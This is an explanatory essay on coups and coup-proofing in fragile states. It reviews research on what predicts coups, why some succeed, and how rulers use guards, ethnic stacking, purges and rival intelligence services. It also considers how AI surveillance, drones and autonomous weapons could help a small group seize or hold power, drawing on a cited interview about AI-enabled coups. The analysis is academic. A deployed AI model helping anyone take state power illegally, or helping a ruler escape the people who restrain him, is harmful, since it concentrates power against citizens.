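# How advanced AI could change coups and coup-proofing in fragile states

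## What a coup is, what predicts one and how it succeeds

A coup d'état, or coup, is an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the person who governs the state. Coups are usually fast, and most are bloodless. They have brought down both elected presidents and dictators, and about half of all attempts since 1950 have succeeded. They are very rare in long-established democracies but a constant danger in fragile states, meaning states with weak institutions, little revenue and incomplete control of their territory or armed forces.

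A ruler in a fragile state has good reason to fear the army. Coup-proofing is what rulers do to make a coup less likely to be tried or to succeed. Until recently, nearly all of it involved managing people, such as by promoting relatives, paying officers well and setting one armed force to watch another. AI adds other methods. Software can search phone records and camera footage for signs of disloyalty, armed drones can strike mutineers while the infantry stays in its barracks, and autonomous weapons may eventually do work that now requires soldiers. Plotters could use the same tools. Whether AI makes it easier or harder for a small group to seize a weak state depends on how coups work, and political scientists learned most of what they know about that from coups that didn't involve AI.

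### Telling a coup from its neighbours

Much of the research uses one dataset, which Powell and Thyne (2011) present in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They merged fourteen earlier lists whose compilers had disagreed about who can carry out a coup and by what means. They defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, with each term excluding events that others had counted. Many later researchers have adopted this definition.

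A coup has to target the chief executive. When some Nepalese police rose against their officers over poor food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so the event was a mutiny. In 1959 Argentine officers forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but left him in office, so that was not a coup either.

A coup, unlike a rebellion or an invasion, is carried out by people inside the state. The FMLN guerrillas who attacked El Salvador's government in 1981 were rebels, because no part of the government helped them, although they urged the army to defect. Idi Amin fell to an invasion in 1979, when Tanzania's army drove him out. A coup can still have foreign backing. The CIA played a large part in the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq, but Iranians carried it out, so it counts as a coup. Powell and Thyne excluded 18 candidate events from their list of coups because foreign governments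 or mercenaries were the main actors. Takeovers like those in the Comoros, where hired soldiers worked with local politicians, are therefore borderline cases.

The insiders who attempt a coup can be civilians. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he lacked support in the army. Civilians often start a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds, so a definition that counts only military plotters would miss attempts like Dia's. Leaving out such failures would make coups look more successful than they are.

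Illegality matters because soldiers can press a government without breaking the law. A Thai general who bluntly advised the prime minister to resign in 2008, for example, did nothing unlawful. "Overt" rules out plots and rumours, which newspapers often miss and governments have a motive to invent as a pretext for arrests. Excluding them makes the data more reliable, but it also means that plots the police break up in advance are mostly missing, so the data can't be used to measure how often surveillance works. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a rival list that includes conspiracies, but only those that came to light.

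In a self-coup, by contrast, a leader who came to power legally keeps or extends that power illegally, for example by shutting down a parliament. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events because the threat came from the executive rather than being directed at it. This distinction is easy to lose in an argument about AI, since a technology that protects a president from the army may also free the same president from the courts.

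A coup usually counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The men who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held it for three, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It would be more natural to ask whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but their aims are hard to establish because coup leaders nearly always say they want democracy.

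### How many there have been

By these rules, there were 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became less common, with smaller surges in the mid-1970s and early 1990s.

The dataset has grown since. *Coups and regimes* uses the October 2024 version and counts 491 attempts, still with about half successful. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024. In Africa alone, soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, Burkina Faso twice in 2022, Niger and Gabon in 2023, and Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. They failed in Benin in December 2025 and in Niger on 29 August 2026. Adding the four attempts of 2025 and 2026 to the 491 gives a provisional total of roughly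 495. Powell entered the Niger attempt tentatively on the day it happened, before allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reported its failure, and has warned that coming updates will revise the data substantially.

### What predicts an attempt

Scholars have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and a researcher can make many of them look important by picking a convenient set of control variables. *When to Expect a Coup D’État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) addresses this problem with extreme-bounds analysis, a method that runs a huge number of statistical models to check whether a given variable keeps its effect whatever else is in the model.

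They drew 66 variables from 42 earlier studies. Every regression included the seven that earlier studies had used most: income per head, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. They tested each of the other 59 alongside every possible combination of up to three of the rest. This took more than 32,000 regressions for each variable, and over three million in all, on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They called a variable robust if at least 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

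Slow economic growth and past coups, especially recent ones, passed the test. Of the 59 other variables, only eight passed when the models controlled for differences between world regions, and only one would have passed a stricter 95 per cent test. Government crises, purges and strikes went with more coups. So did repression, which is some evidence against the simple idea that harsh regimes deter plotters. Secure property rights and democratic neighbours went with fewer coups, as did population growth, which Gassebner and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. When the models controlled for fixed differences between individual countries, civil war and a small population also passed.

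Income per head and democracy both failed the test, although a large share of the earlier studies had included them. The characteristics of the military and the available measures of coup-proofing also failed. But the test is severe, and Gassebner and colleagues insist that a variable that fails it may still matter. The whole analysis also measures correlation, not causation. Rulers who expect a coup are the most likely to take precautions, so an effective precaution can easily show no effect in data of this kind.

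Later work supports the broad picture more than the details. The International Monetary Fund's *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) treated coups as a symptom of fragility and used event studies and machine learning to look for conditions that change before one. It also pointed to worsening economic, political or security conditions, with particular attention to how they interact. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by master's students at the London School of Economics, covered 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. A coup in the previous five years was associated with about ten percentage points more predicted risk, so the effect of past coups holds up well. The effect of growth does not, since growth was a weak predictor on its own. The students suggest that a bad economy raises the risk by leaving a government unable to pay its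 soldiers and keep its elites content. Their strongest predictor by far was the influence that the armed forces already had in government, whereas the military variables failed in the earlier test. That test and the students' study measured different things about the military and used different methods, so they may disagree less than they seem to.

These models can identify countries at high risk of a coup but can't predict exactly when one will happen, as the students acknowledge. Their model rated Burkina Faso as high-risk before its coups of 2022. The factors that predict coup attempts are also of little use in predicting which ones will succeed.

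### Why some coups succeed

The most influential explanation of why some coups succeed and others fail comes from *Seizing Power* (2014) by Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College. Singh argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Older explanations treated a coup either as a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a sort of violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

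When a coup begins, most of the army belongs to neither side. Uncommitted units have to choose quickly and with poor information, and choosing wrongly can mean prison or death. Their officers also do not want to fire on fellow soldiers or lose their own men in a lost cause. So each commander tries to guess which side the other commanders will support, and joins it. The coup succeeds if enough of them expect it to, even if most of the army privately prefers the government, and it fails if enough of them expect it to fail.

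This explains why coups are seldom bloody, since the losing side gives up once it sees which way the others are going. It also explains why plotters target broadcasting stations and prominent bases, which are of little use in a long fight but whose capture is strong evidence that somebody new is in charge. Singh argues that the plotters' announcement matters less for its complaints about the old government than for its claim that the outcome is already settled.

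Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, describes three kinds of evidence that Singh uses: a game-theoretic model, a statistical analysis of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and detailed case studies. Seven of the cases are attempts in Ghana, which Singh reconstructed from hundreds of hours of interviews. Officers from both sides mostly said that their political opinions had little to do with their choice, and that they had looked after themselves and their soldiers by joining the side they expected to win. The eighth case is the Soviet attempt of 1991. In Orbach's (2017) account, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's camp, but Yeltsin's people persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their own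 soldiers would obey, called off the assault on the parliament building, and the coup failed.

In a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, 238 of them successful, Singh found that the chance of success rises with the rank of the leaders. Singh sorted the attempts into those from the top of the army (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who command fighting units) and the bottom (captains and below). The middle and bottom accounted for 197 of the attempts. Generals can summon other commanders, speak with authority and make a takeover look finished, which a sergeant cannot do.

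*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) measures the gap using a later dataset of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, split by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. Attempts by elite officers succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time and attempts by everyone else 29 per cent, so the overall success rate of about one half is an average of two very different kinds of event. The categories differ slightly from Singh's because they are based on political position. Colonel Nasser's move against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, for example, counts as an elite coup because Nasser already sat in the ruling junta. The paper also counts an attempt as successful only if its leaders hold power for ten days.

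This gap fits more than one theory. Mitchell Sutton, reviewing Singh's book for *Australian Outlook*, suggested that higher-ranking plotters may succeed because they command more troops. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, gives this force view some further support, finding that coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. But news of the capture would also help persuade wavering officers that the coup will succeed, so this finding fits both theories too. The Soviet case does help distinguish them, because the stronger side lost, but it is only one case.

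People who stage coups often accuse the government of mismanaging the economy and lowering living standards, as John Mukum Mbaku writes in allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026). Such grievances may well explain why an attempt happens, but Singh's interviews suggest that they have less effect on how it ends.

Orbach thinks that Singh took this too far, and his review gives two good historical examples. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. They assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. This was the right message according to Singh's theory, but it failed once it was clear that Hitler had survived, because everybody knew how ordinary soldiers felt about him. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were beginning to lean towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion. No officer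 could expect others to defy an emperor they regarded as divine. Orbach also complains that seven of Singh's eight cases come from a single country.

Rabinowitz raises a related worry that a regime's popularity may determine in advance whether anyone will believe the plotters' announcement. In one of Singh's own Ghanaian cases, from 1967, the plotters controlled the message for a time, but the attempt failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. The 2016 attempt in Turkey also failed, even though soldiers had seized the state broadcaster.

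These objections limit Singh's theory more than they refute it. In Berlin and Tokyo, officers were still asking what other officers would do, and they inferred the answer from ideology. Force and grievance also seem to matter largely by changing what uncommitted units expect. But the objections do undermine the idea that plotters can create whatever expectation they like by reading a statement on the radio. That was always doubtful where people had strong prior beliefs, and it is more doubtful now that a president can respond by phone.

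### When an officer joins

A small calculation shows how much work expectations do. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Gassebner and colleagues start from the economics of crime and write the expected value of a coup to a plotter as the chance of success times the gain, plus the chance of failure times the (negative) result of failing. The same reasoning applies to an officer deciding whether to join. Let *p* be the officer's belief about the chance of success, *b* the gain from being on the winning side, and *c* the cost of joining a coup that fails. Give staying out a value of zero. The officer gains by joining if

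*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

An officer who would lose as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one will join once success looks more likely than not. If they would lose three times as much as they would gain, the chance of success must look higher than 3/4. If they would lose nine times as much, it must look higher than 9/10, and hardly any plot will look that likely to succeed.

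Suppose every officer in an army has a threshold of one half. If they all think the plotters have a 40 per cent chance, nobody joins and the coup fails. If some piece of news then lifts that belief to 60 per cent, everybody joins and the coup succeeds, even though the officers' weapons, pay and opinions of the president haven't changed.

Staying out is also risky, because victorious plotters may punish those who did not join. If that punishment is *d*, the threshold for joining falls to *c*/(*b* + *c* + *d*). With a gain of 1, a loss from failure of 3 and a punishment of 2 for staying out, it drops from 3/4 to 1/2. Capozza (2026) builds a fuller model of this fear in *When Coups Win*. Since losers face a purge, the undecided rush to join the likely winner. But nobody wants to help a junta into power if its reputation is too savage.

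Capozza also argues that the success rate stays at one half because plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk of execution. The share of coups that succeed would therefore reflect how much risk plotters will accept, and would be a poor measure of how strong regimes are. If that is right, a ruler who installs better defences should see fewer attempts, but the remaining attempts may succeed just as often. Anyone judging whether drones or surveillance protect a regime would have to estimate how many coups they deterred, which is harder than counting attempts.

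### Keeping a plot secret

Plotters must first find one another without being caught. Gassebner and colleagues list secrecy among the conditions for a coup, and describe how rulers break an army into many small parts to make secret coordination harder. Secrecy is also harder to keep as a plot grows. As a second illustrative calculation, suppose that each recruit has a 3 per cent chance of giving the plot away, by informing, boasting or making a mistake, and that these chances are independent. A plot of *n* people then stays secret with probability 0.97 to the power *n*, which is 0.74 for 10 people, just under one half for 23 and 0.05 for 100.

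Surveillance enters as a higher chance of discovery per person. The table adds a case in which it doubles.

| People in the plot | Stays secret at 3% per person | Stays secret at 6% per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

A plot with five members, each at 6 per cent risk, is about as safe as one with ten members, each at 3 per cent. So if one technology doubles the risk to each plotter and another halves the number of plotters needed, the two effects roughly cancel out. AI could plausibly do both, which is one reason to distrust quick answers about its overall effect.

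The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the risks are not independent. Plotters recruit people they trust, which lowers the risk, but one arrest can expose everybody at once. Still, the chance of keeping a plot secret falls steeply as the number of plotters grows, and this does not depend on the exact figure. It explains why plotters recruit few people in advance and rely on the uncommitted to join later.

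### Four questions

The two calculations depend on different factors, and technology can change each separately. This raises three questions about any coup or defence against one. A fourth arises from what happens after the coup is prevented or won.

A coup needs only some people's cooperation, so the size of the army is a poor guide to how many must agree. In Capozza's model, a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the ruler, and having more people adds nothing. The relevant number is how many people could stop the attempt by refusing to take part. Weapons that need fewer people to operate them may lower that number.

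The chance that plotters will be caught depends on how many people are involved, how much risk each of them adds, and whom the state is watching. A camera network that follows demonstrators through a capital may reveal very little about a colonel who talks to two friends in an officers' mess.

A new weapon can change what uncommitted units expect to happen in a coup, even if it is never used, if their officers believe it will decide the fight. But the officers also have to judge who will control it on the day. Drones that everyone expects to stay with the president discourage officers from joining a coup, but if the drones' operators might change sides, officers still can't tell who will win.

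Tom Davidson, who studies AI and power at the research organisation Forethought, says in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that rulers have always had to keep certain people content and that those people have limited what rulers could do. Soldiers belong to the society they police, and in Ghana widespread discontent once led a military government to hand power back. Davidson argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace many of the people whose cooperation a government now needs, and so remove the restraint they impose. In a fragile state, AI may also make the government depend on new people, because a government that cannot build or repair its own drones has to rely on whoever can.

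## How rulers guard against coups, and how well each method works

Rulers who fear their officers can make a coup harder to carry out, for example by splitting the army into rival forces, or make officers less inclined to try one, for example by raising military pay. Most rulers use several methods at once, so researchers have trouble telling which ones work.

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined why coups had stopped in some of the countries most prone to them. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in 1970, was still president in 1999. Saddam Hussein was also still president of Iraq, and both men had survived military defeats. Quinlivan found that these two regimes and the Saudi monarchy shared five practices. They gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion. They kept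 a second army alongside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. They also encouraged professional expertise in the regular army and spent heavily on all of these measures.

Three cases in which rulers survived can show how rulers guard against coups but not how often their methods work, because the cases leave out rulers who tried the same methods and fell. The later history of Iraq and Syria does fit the argument, since neither dictatorship fell to a coup. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son in 2024.

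### Counterbalancing and presidential guards

Counterbalancing means keeping armed units, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a party militia, outside the regular army's command so that they can fight the army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that it is crucial for these units to report to the regime independently of the military chain of command.

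In Quinlivan's account, such a force has to be strong enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight disloyal troops near the places that matter, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It also needs the same kind of equipment as the army so that officers take it seriously. Saudi planners in the 1970s put the regular army in remote bases near the borders and stationed the National Guard, which recruits from tribes with old ties to the royal family, between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single large brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. Saddam sent it to the front that autumn but sent one of its units back to protect the regime.

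De Bruin ran the most careful test of whether counterbalancing works. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to record who commanded, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, and where it was deployed (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Unlike many earlier researchers, she included rulers who counterbalanced and fell anyway. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But those rulers did not face fewer attempts, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force.

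The lower success rate has two plausible explanations. Commanders of separate forces seldom meet, so plotters have trouble coordinating with all of them. Members of a guard also have reason to resist, because a junta would probably demote or disband them and can't credibly promise otherwise. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the guards' reasons to resist mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating. This fits Singh's coordination theory, since an officer who knows that one unit will fight has less reason to expect a quick victory.

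She attributes the extra attempts to resentment. Officers who see money and status going to a rival force may decide to act while they still can. The risk seems to depend on the type of force. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Modibo Keita of Mali created a militia and was overthrown. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana was also overthrown, although he had created a presidential guard.

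Capozza's argument implies that better defences reduce the number of coup attempts but not their success rate. De Bruin found the opposite, perhaps because officers who expect to lose their position anyway will accept worse odds.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions, according to *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a review of the field by Sudduth (2016). Powell found in 2012 that a large paramilitary force relative to the army was associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successes, but that the number of rival organisations had no effect. Böhmelt and Pilster found in 2015 that attempts were least common at moderate levels of counterbalancing, and that counterbalancing had no effect on whether they succeeded. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. Most studies counted forces using the *Military Balance*, a yearly survey whose country experts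 don't always define a paramilitary force in the same way. De Bruin checked whether each force was independent of the army, which is closer to what counterbalancing means, so her finding about success deserves more weight. That finding doesn't cover coups by the guard itself, such as the one that removed Niger's president in 2023.

### Ethnic stacking

Some rulers stack the army, filling key posts or whole units with people from their own ethnic group, region or faith. The ruler often knows these people or their families, and they can expect to lose their positions if the ruler falls. Saddam Hussein used party files that recorded each member's tribal ties. He put associates he trusted in important posts and moved those he doubted to minor ones.

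A ruler who fills his security forces from his own religious or ethnic group is limited by its size. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of the population, so Quinlivan calculated that a force containing every Alawite man of that age would have 13.7 members for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order by force in Northern Ireland took about 20. So a minority of this size can just about police a country if nearly all its young men serve, but it can't also supply a large field army. A single division needs roughly 10,000 men in the lower ranks, which takes a community of more than 70,000 even if every man in his twenties and thirties joins. Rulers who want larger forces have to recruit outsiders and reserve the sensitive posts for their own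 people.

Leaders also provoke violent resistance from officers when they try to build an ethnically stacked army or dismantle one that a predecessor built, Harkness (2016) found in *The ethnic army and the state*. The study used new data on African armies and ethnic politics, along with case studies, to examine decolonisation and democratisation. Earlier cross-national studies had found little consistent link between ethnicity and coups. Kenya's only coup attempt, as Harkness recounts in *When Soldiers Rebel*, came while President Daniel arap Moi was dismantling the stacked army he had inherited. Moi had begun by purging the high command. Junior Luo and Kikuyu officers then seized Nairobi's airport and the radio station, before loyal army units put them down.

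Syria's history suggests that a ruler who starts stacking the top military posts with one group faces the danger of a coup mostly during the transition. Over two decades of coups and purges, Kurdish, Sunni, Druze and Isma'ili officers lost their places one group after another, and the coups stopped only when Alawites held nearly all the top positions.

### Purges, rotation and divided commands

A purge takes soldiers and weapons away from people the ruler distrusts. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, studied purges of whole ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa, combining an existing dataset on which groups hold power with new data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. Excluding a group from the central government made a coup less likely and a civil war more likely. Rulers were especially inclined to purge the allies who had helped them take power. In the three years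 after such a purge, the former allies and their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than while they held top posts.

Roessler attributes these purges to distrust that the factions in a new regime cannot resolve. Each faction has followers in the army, and none can prove to the others that it won't use them in a coup. Each therefore has a reason to strike first, even if all would prefer to keep sharing power.

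The timing of a purge matters for the same reason. Sudduth notes that officers who see a purge coming may launch a coup to prevent it. If so, purges are safest when rivals are temporarily too weak to respond, and rulers may leave the most dangerous officers alone. Saddam Hussein purged the ruling party within about a month of becoming president in 1979. Rulers can also purge rivals after a failed coup, as Turkey's government did in 2016. The risk of provoking a coup may also explain why purges were associated with more coups in the tests by Gassebner and colleagues but with fewer in Roessler's. Officers who expect to be dismissed still command troops, while a group that the ruler shut out years ago no longer does.

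A milder method is to move commanders often, since soldiers may become personally loyal to one who stays in the same post for years. Rulers also divide commands, restrict communication between branches and forbid joint exercises, so that officers can't easily coordinate. Saudi Arabia has limited the fuel for its air force's training flights, which keeps the planes from going far. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from case studies of countries like Iraq and Libya, which used them alongside all the others, so their separate effect is unknown.

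### Pay and privileges

Well-paid officers have less to gain from a coup and more to lose. But money for the army also buys vehicles, weapons and influence that officers can use if they later decide to attempt one. The statistical studies that Sudduth reviews find that higher military spending is associated with more successful coups. Spending on the army is also hard to cut, because officers who expect a cut may overthrow the government to stop it. Milan Svolik, a political scientist, adds that they may do so by mistake, because soldiers rarely know exactly what an autocrat is planning and can take an ordinary delay for a broken promise.

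Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best method depends on who is plotting. They use data on public spending and officers' salaries in the Middle East and North Africa, and treat senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers as separate threats with different motives and opportunities. Spending that enriches generals may do little for lower-ranking officers. Coups led by elites succeed far more often than others, so a method that placates only the lower ranks leaves the greater danger in place.

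### Rival intelligence services

A ruler who relies on one intelligence chief has no way to check what that person reports. The regimes that Quinlivan studied therefore ran several agencies with overlapping duties and separate lines to the leadership, so that if one concealed a plot, another might reveal it. Much of the agencies' work was monitoring the security forces themselves. Iraq also watched the public closely. Failing to register for its 1987 census was punishable by death, and the completed forms went to local security offices for ongoing reference.

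The coup data can't show how many plots intelligence services have foiled. De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely after a ruler created a new intelligence service, which shows that the method can also provoke officers, but not that established services fail.

### Foreign protectors

A foreign patron can promise to send troops, or station them near the capital, so that plotters have to plan for soldiers they can't recruit. In 1964, for example, French troops restored President Léon M'ba of Gabon after soldiers deposed him.

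The quantitative evidence on alliances concerns protection from other states. According to Sudduth's review, Brown and colleagues (2015) examined global data from 1970 to 2001 and found that rulers who had weakened their armies to prevent coups compensated with alliances and weapons of mass destruction. This helps explain how a coup-proofed regime can survive among hostile neighbours. Whether a foreign patron will also rescue the ruler from a coup depends on the patron's domestic politics.

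### The guardianship dilemma

All these methods run into the same difficulty, known as the guardianship dilemma. A ruler needs an army to fight rebels or a hostile neighbour, but an army that can defeat a serious rebellion can also overthrow the ruler. Weakening the army makes the rebels more dangerous. The ruler can try to buy the army's loyalty instead, but the generals know that the government will want to cut their budget once the war ends.

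In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Sudduth also describes, the budget problem can produce three different kinds of army. If the rebels hardly affect the ruler's income, the ruler keeps a weak army and lets the war drag on. If they affect it more, the ruler may build a medium-sized army, which can win the war but then has reason to seize power before the government shrinks it. Or the ruler may build an army so large that nobody could shrink it later. This reassures the generals, so they have less need for a coup, but it gives them great influence over the government.

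*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that the usual reasoning is flawed. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its war, so a stronger enemy makes seizing power less attractive. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can keep the army loyal with some mix of rewards and restrictions, though the restrictions may make it fight less well. In their model, the risk of a coup comes from the ruler's uncertainty about the threat. Generals usually understand the threat better than the ruler does, and a ruler who overestimates it will give them more resources than is safe.

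The evidence is mixed on whether a dangerous enemy makes soldiers more loyal. Using global data from 1950 to 2011, Bell and Sudduth found that coup attempts were more likely during civil wars, especially when the rebels were strong, which is hard to reconcile with greater loyalty. But the wartime attempts were also less likely to succeed, as one would expect if frustrated officers were taking risks they would normally avoid.

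*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds a second way for soldiers to betray the ruler. Besides staging a coup, they can stand aside while a popular uprising or rebellion overthrows the regime. Paine assumes that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, because a new government also needs soldiers. Its officers therefore have little reason to risk their lives for the old ruler, even if they don't want to rule themselves. They will fight hard only against a radical movement that threatens to destroy the whole elite, including the officers.

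Some invented figures show why this matters. They leave out coups, so the only danger is that the army won't fight. Suppose that, if it fights, a competent army defeats an uprising 80 per cent of the time, and a weaker but more devoted army does so 40 per cent of the time.

| Army | Kind of uprising | Chance the army fights | Chance the ruler survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Moderate | 0.4 | 0.32 |
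| Devoted but weaker | Moderate | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Competent | Radical | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Devoted but weaker | Radical | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Against moderates, the ruler is slightly better off with the weaker army, even though that army wins half as often as the competent one when it fights. Against radicals, the competent army doubles the ruler's chances. In older theories, a ruler invests in competence when the outside threat is strong. Paine concludes that the threat must also frighten the officers.

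The Arab uprisings of 2011 support the first part of this argument and complicate the second. Tunisia's army did stand aside, and President Ben Ali fell. But the army was small and poorly funded, and Ben Ali had deliberately neglected it in favour of the Interior Ministry's police. Risa Brooks, whose work Sudduth summarises, argues that its officers abandoned him because they had little to lose. Neglecting an army to keep it weak therefore does not make it loyal, and may give it a reason to abandon the ruler.

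### What coup-proofing costs

The best-documented drawback of coup-proofing is that it weakens armies in battle. Officers promoted for loyalty have less reason to learn to lead, and units that never train together coordinate badly. In another study that Sudduth reviews, Pilster and Böhmelt compared attackers and defenders in battles between 1965 and 1999. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defender killed.

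Iraq offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, sometimes punished capable ones and kept commanders from talking to one another, and the army fought poorly against Iran for years. Once he feared that he would lose power if he lost the war, he began promoting officers on merit and let them train and communicate. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that the army's performance then improved quickly in 1987 and 1988. The ruler and the enemy stayed the same, so the change in policy is a good candidate for the cause. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki later promoted officers for loyalty too, and built up rival forces. Several scholars blame these policies for the army's poor performance against Islamic State in 2014.

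Guarding against coups may also leave rulers less well informed. When a government excludes an ethnic group, it loses the local go-betweens who told it what was happening in that group's region. Rival agencies can make this worse if each keeps its best information to itself or exaggerates threats to win favour. Having several agencies with overlapping roles may still help to expose plots among officers, even if it leaves the government poorly informed about rebellions in the provinces.

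These weaknesses may make civil war more likely. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) argues that rulers have built up the forces that stop coups and neglected the regular army that has to fight insurgents. Powell also found that civil war was more likely to begin in states with more counterbalancing, using data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. The elite units could in principle help fight insurgents, but Powell (2017), in *Leader survival strategies*, expects the problem to be worst when a ruler is too afraid of a coup to let those units leave the capital.

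Coups can also turn into wars. Most do not, but De Bruin found that the risk is higher when an armed counterweight exists. A guard is useful because it resists a coup, but that resistance also makes the fighting spread. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

Braithwaite and Sudduth, by contrast, found that in autocracies that had already had a civil war, purges of senior officers made another war less likely, perhaps because the purges showed that the ruler was strong enough to carry them out. Their results may differ from Roessler's because they studied purges of individual officers, while he studied purges of whole ethnic groups.

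### Whether the causation runs backwards

Coup-proofing may be a response to the danger of a coup rather than a cause of it, and studies of why rulers adopt these methods support this. Saddam purged and divided his army when a coup seemed likely, while North Vietnam's leaders, who had little fear of one, relaxed control of their army. De Bruin concedes that she can't rule out the same explanation for the coup attempts that follow the creation of a new force. A president who hears of a plot may create a militia, and the plotters may go ahead anyway.

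But the objection weakens some findings more than others. If frightened rulers counterbalance most, coups against them should succeed more often than average, unless counterbalancing helps. De Bruin found that they succeed less often, so this bias would tend to make counterbalancing look less effective than it is. Fear alone also doesn't easily explain why coup attempts rise after rulers create militias but not detectably after they create presidential guards, which a frightened ruler would surely want too. Resentment therefore probably plays some part, although the comparison is only suggestive.

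*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article covering the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less common but that long-serving rulers still ran a high risk of being overthrown in one. Sophisticated coup-proofing ended the cycles of repeated coups and gave rulers more time in power, but it didn't necessarily make officers less willing to attempt a coup. This is consistent with De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing defeats coups without deterring them.

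### Where each method depends on people

Every method works only if certain people stay loyal and the ruler knows certain things. AI could change either, so the table separates them.

| Method | Whose loyalty it needs | What the ruler has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | Guards who will fire on other soldiers | Whether the guard is plotting |
| Ethnic stacking | Relatives or members of the same group in key posts | Who is tied to whom |
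| Purges | The people who make the arrests | Which officers are disloyal, and whether they expect a purge |
| Rotation and divided commands | Each new commander | Who is building a personal following |
| Pay and privileges | Officers who stay content after they are paid | What would satisfy them |
| Rival intelligence services | Informers and analysts who pass on what they learn | Which agency to believe |
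| Foreign protectors | The patron's government and troops | Whether they will come |

Software that sorts messages, movements and personal ties could supply some of the knowledge in the right-hand column. It would do what Saddam's party files did, but faster and for far more people. It could also make purges more dangerous for the ruler, if officers learn before he acts that the system has flagged them.

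Armed machines would affect loyalty, starting with the ruler's guard. Quinlivan thought a parallel army almost had to be a ground force, because its main task is to stop troops from moving on the capital. Drones that can hit a column of troops on the road weaken this argument, though people still have to command and maintain them.

Machines could also reduce the number of men a ruler needs. Saddam's own tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, and about 14 per cent of Iraqis were men aged 20 to 39, so the tribe could supply roughly 0.14 men of that age per 1,000 Iraqis. To reach the 20 per 1,000 that Northern Ireland required, machines would have to let each man do the work of more than 140. Guarding a palace and a few roads takes far fewer people than policing a country, so a small ruling group could replace outsiders in those posts long before it could replace them everywhere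 else.

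## Comoros, 1975 to 1995: a few dozen hired soldiers take a state

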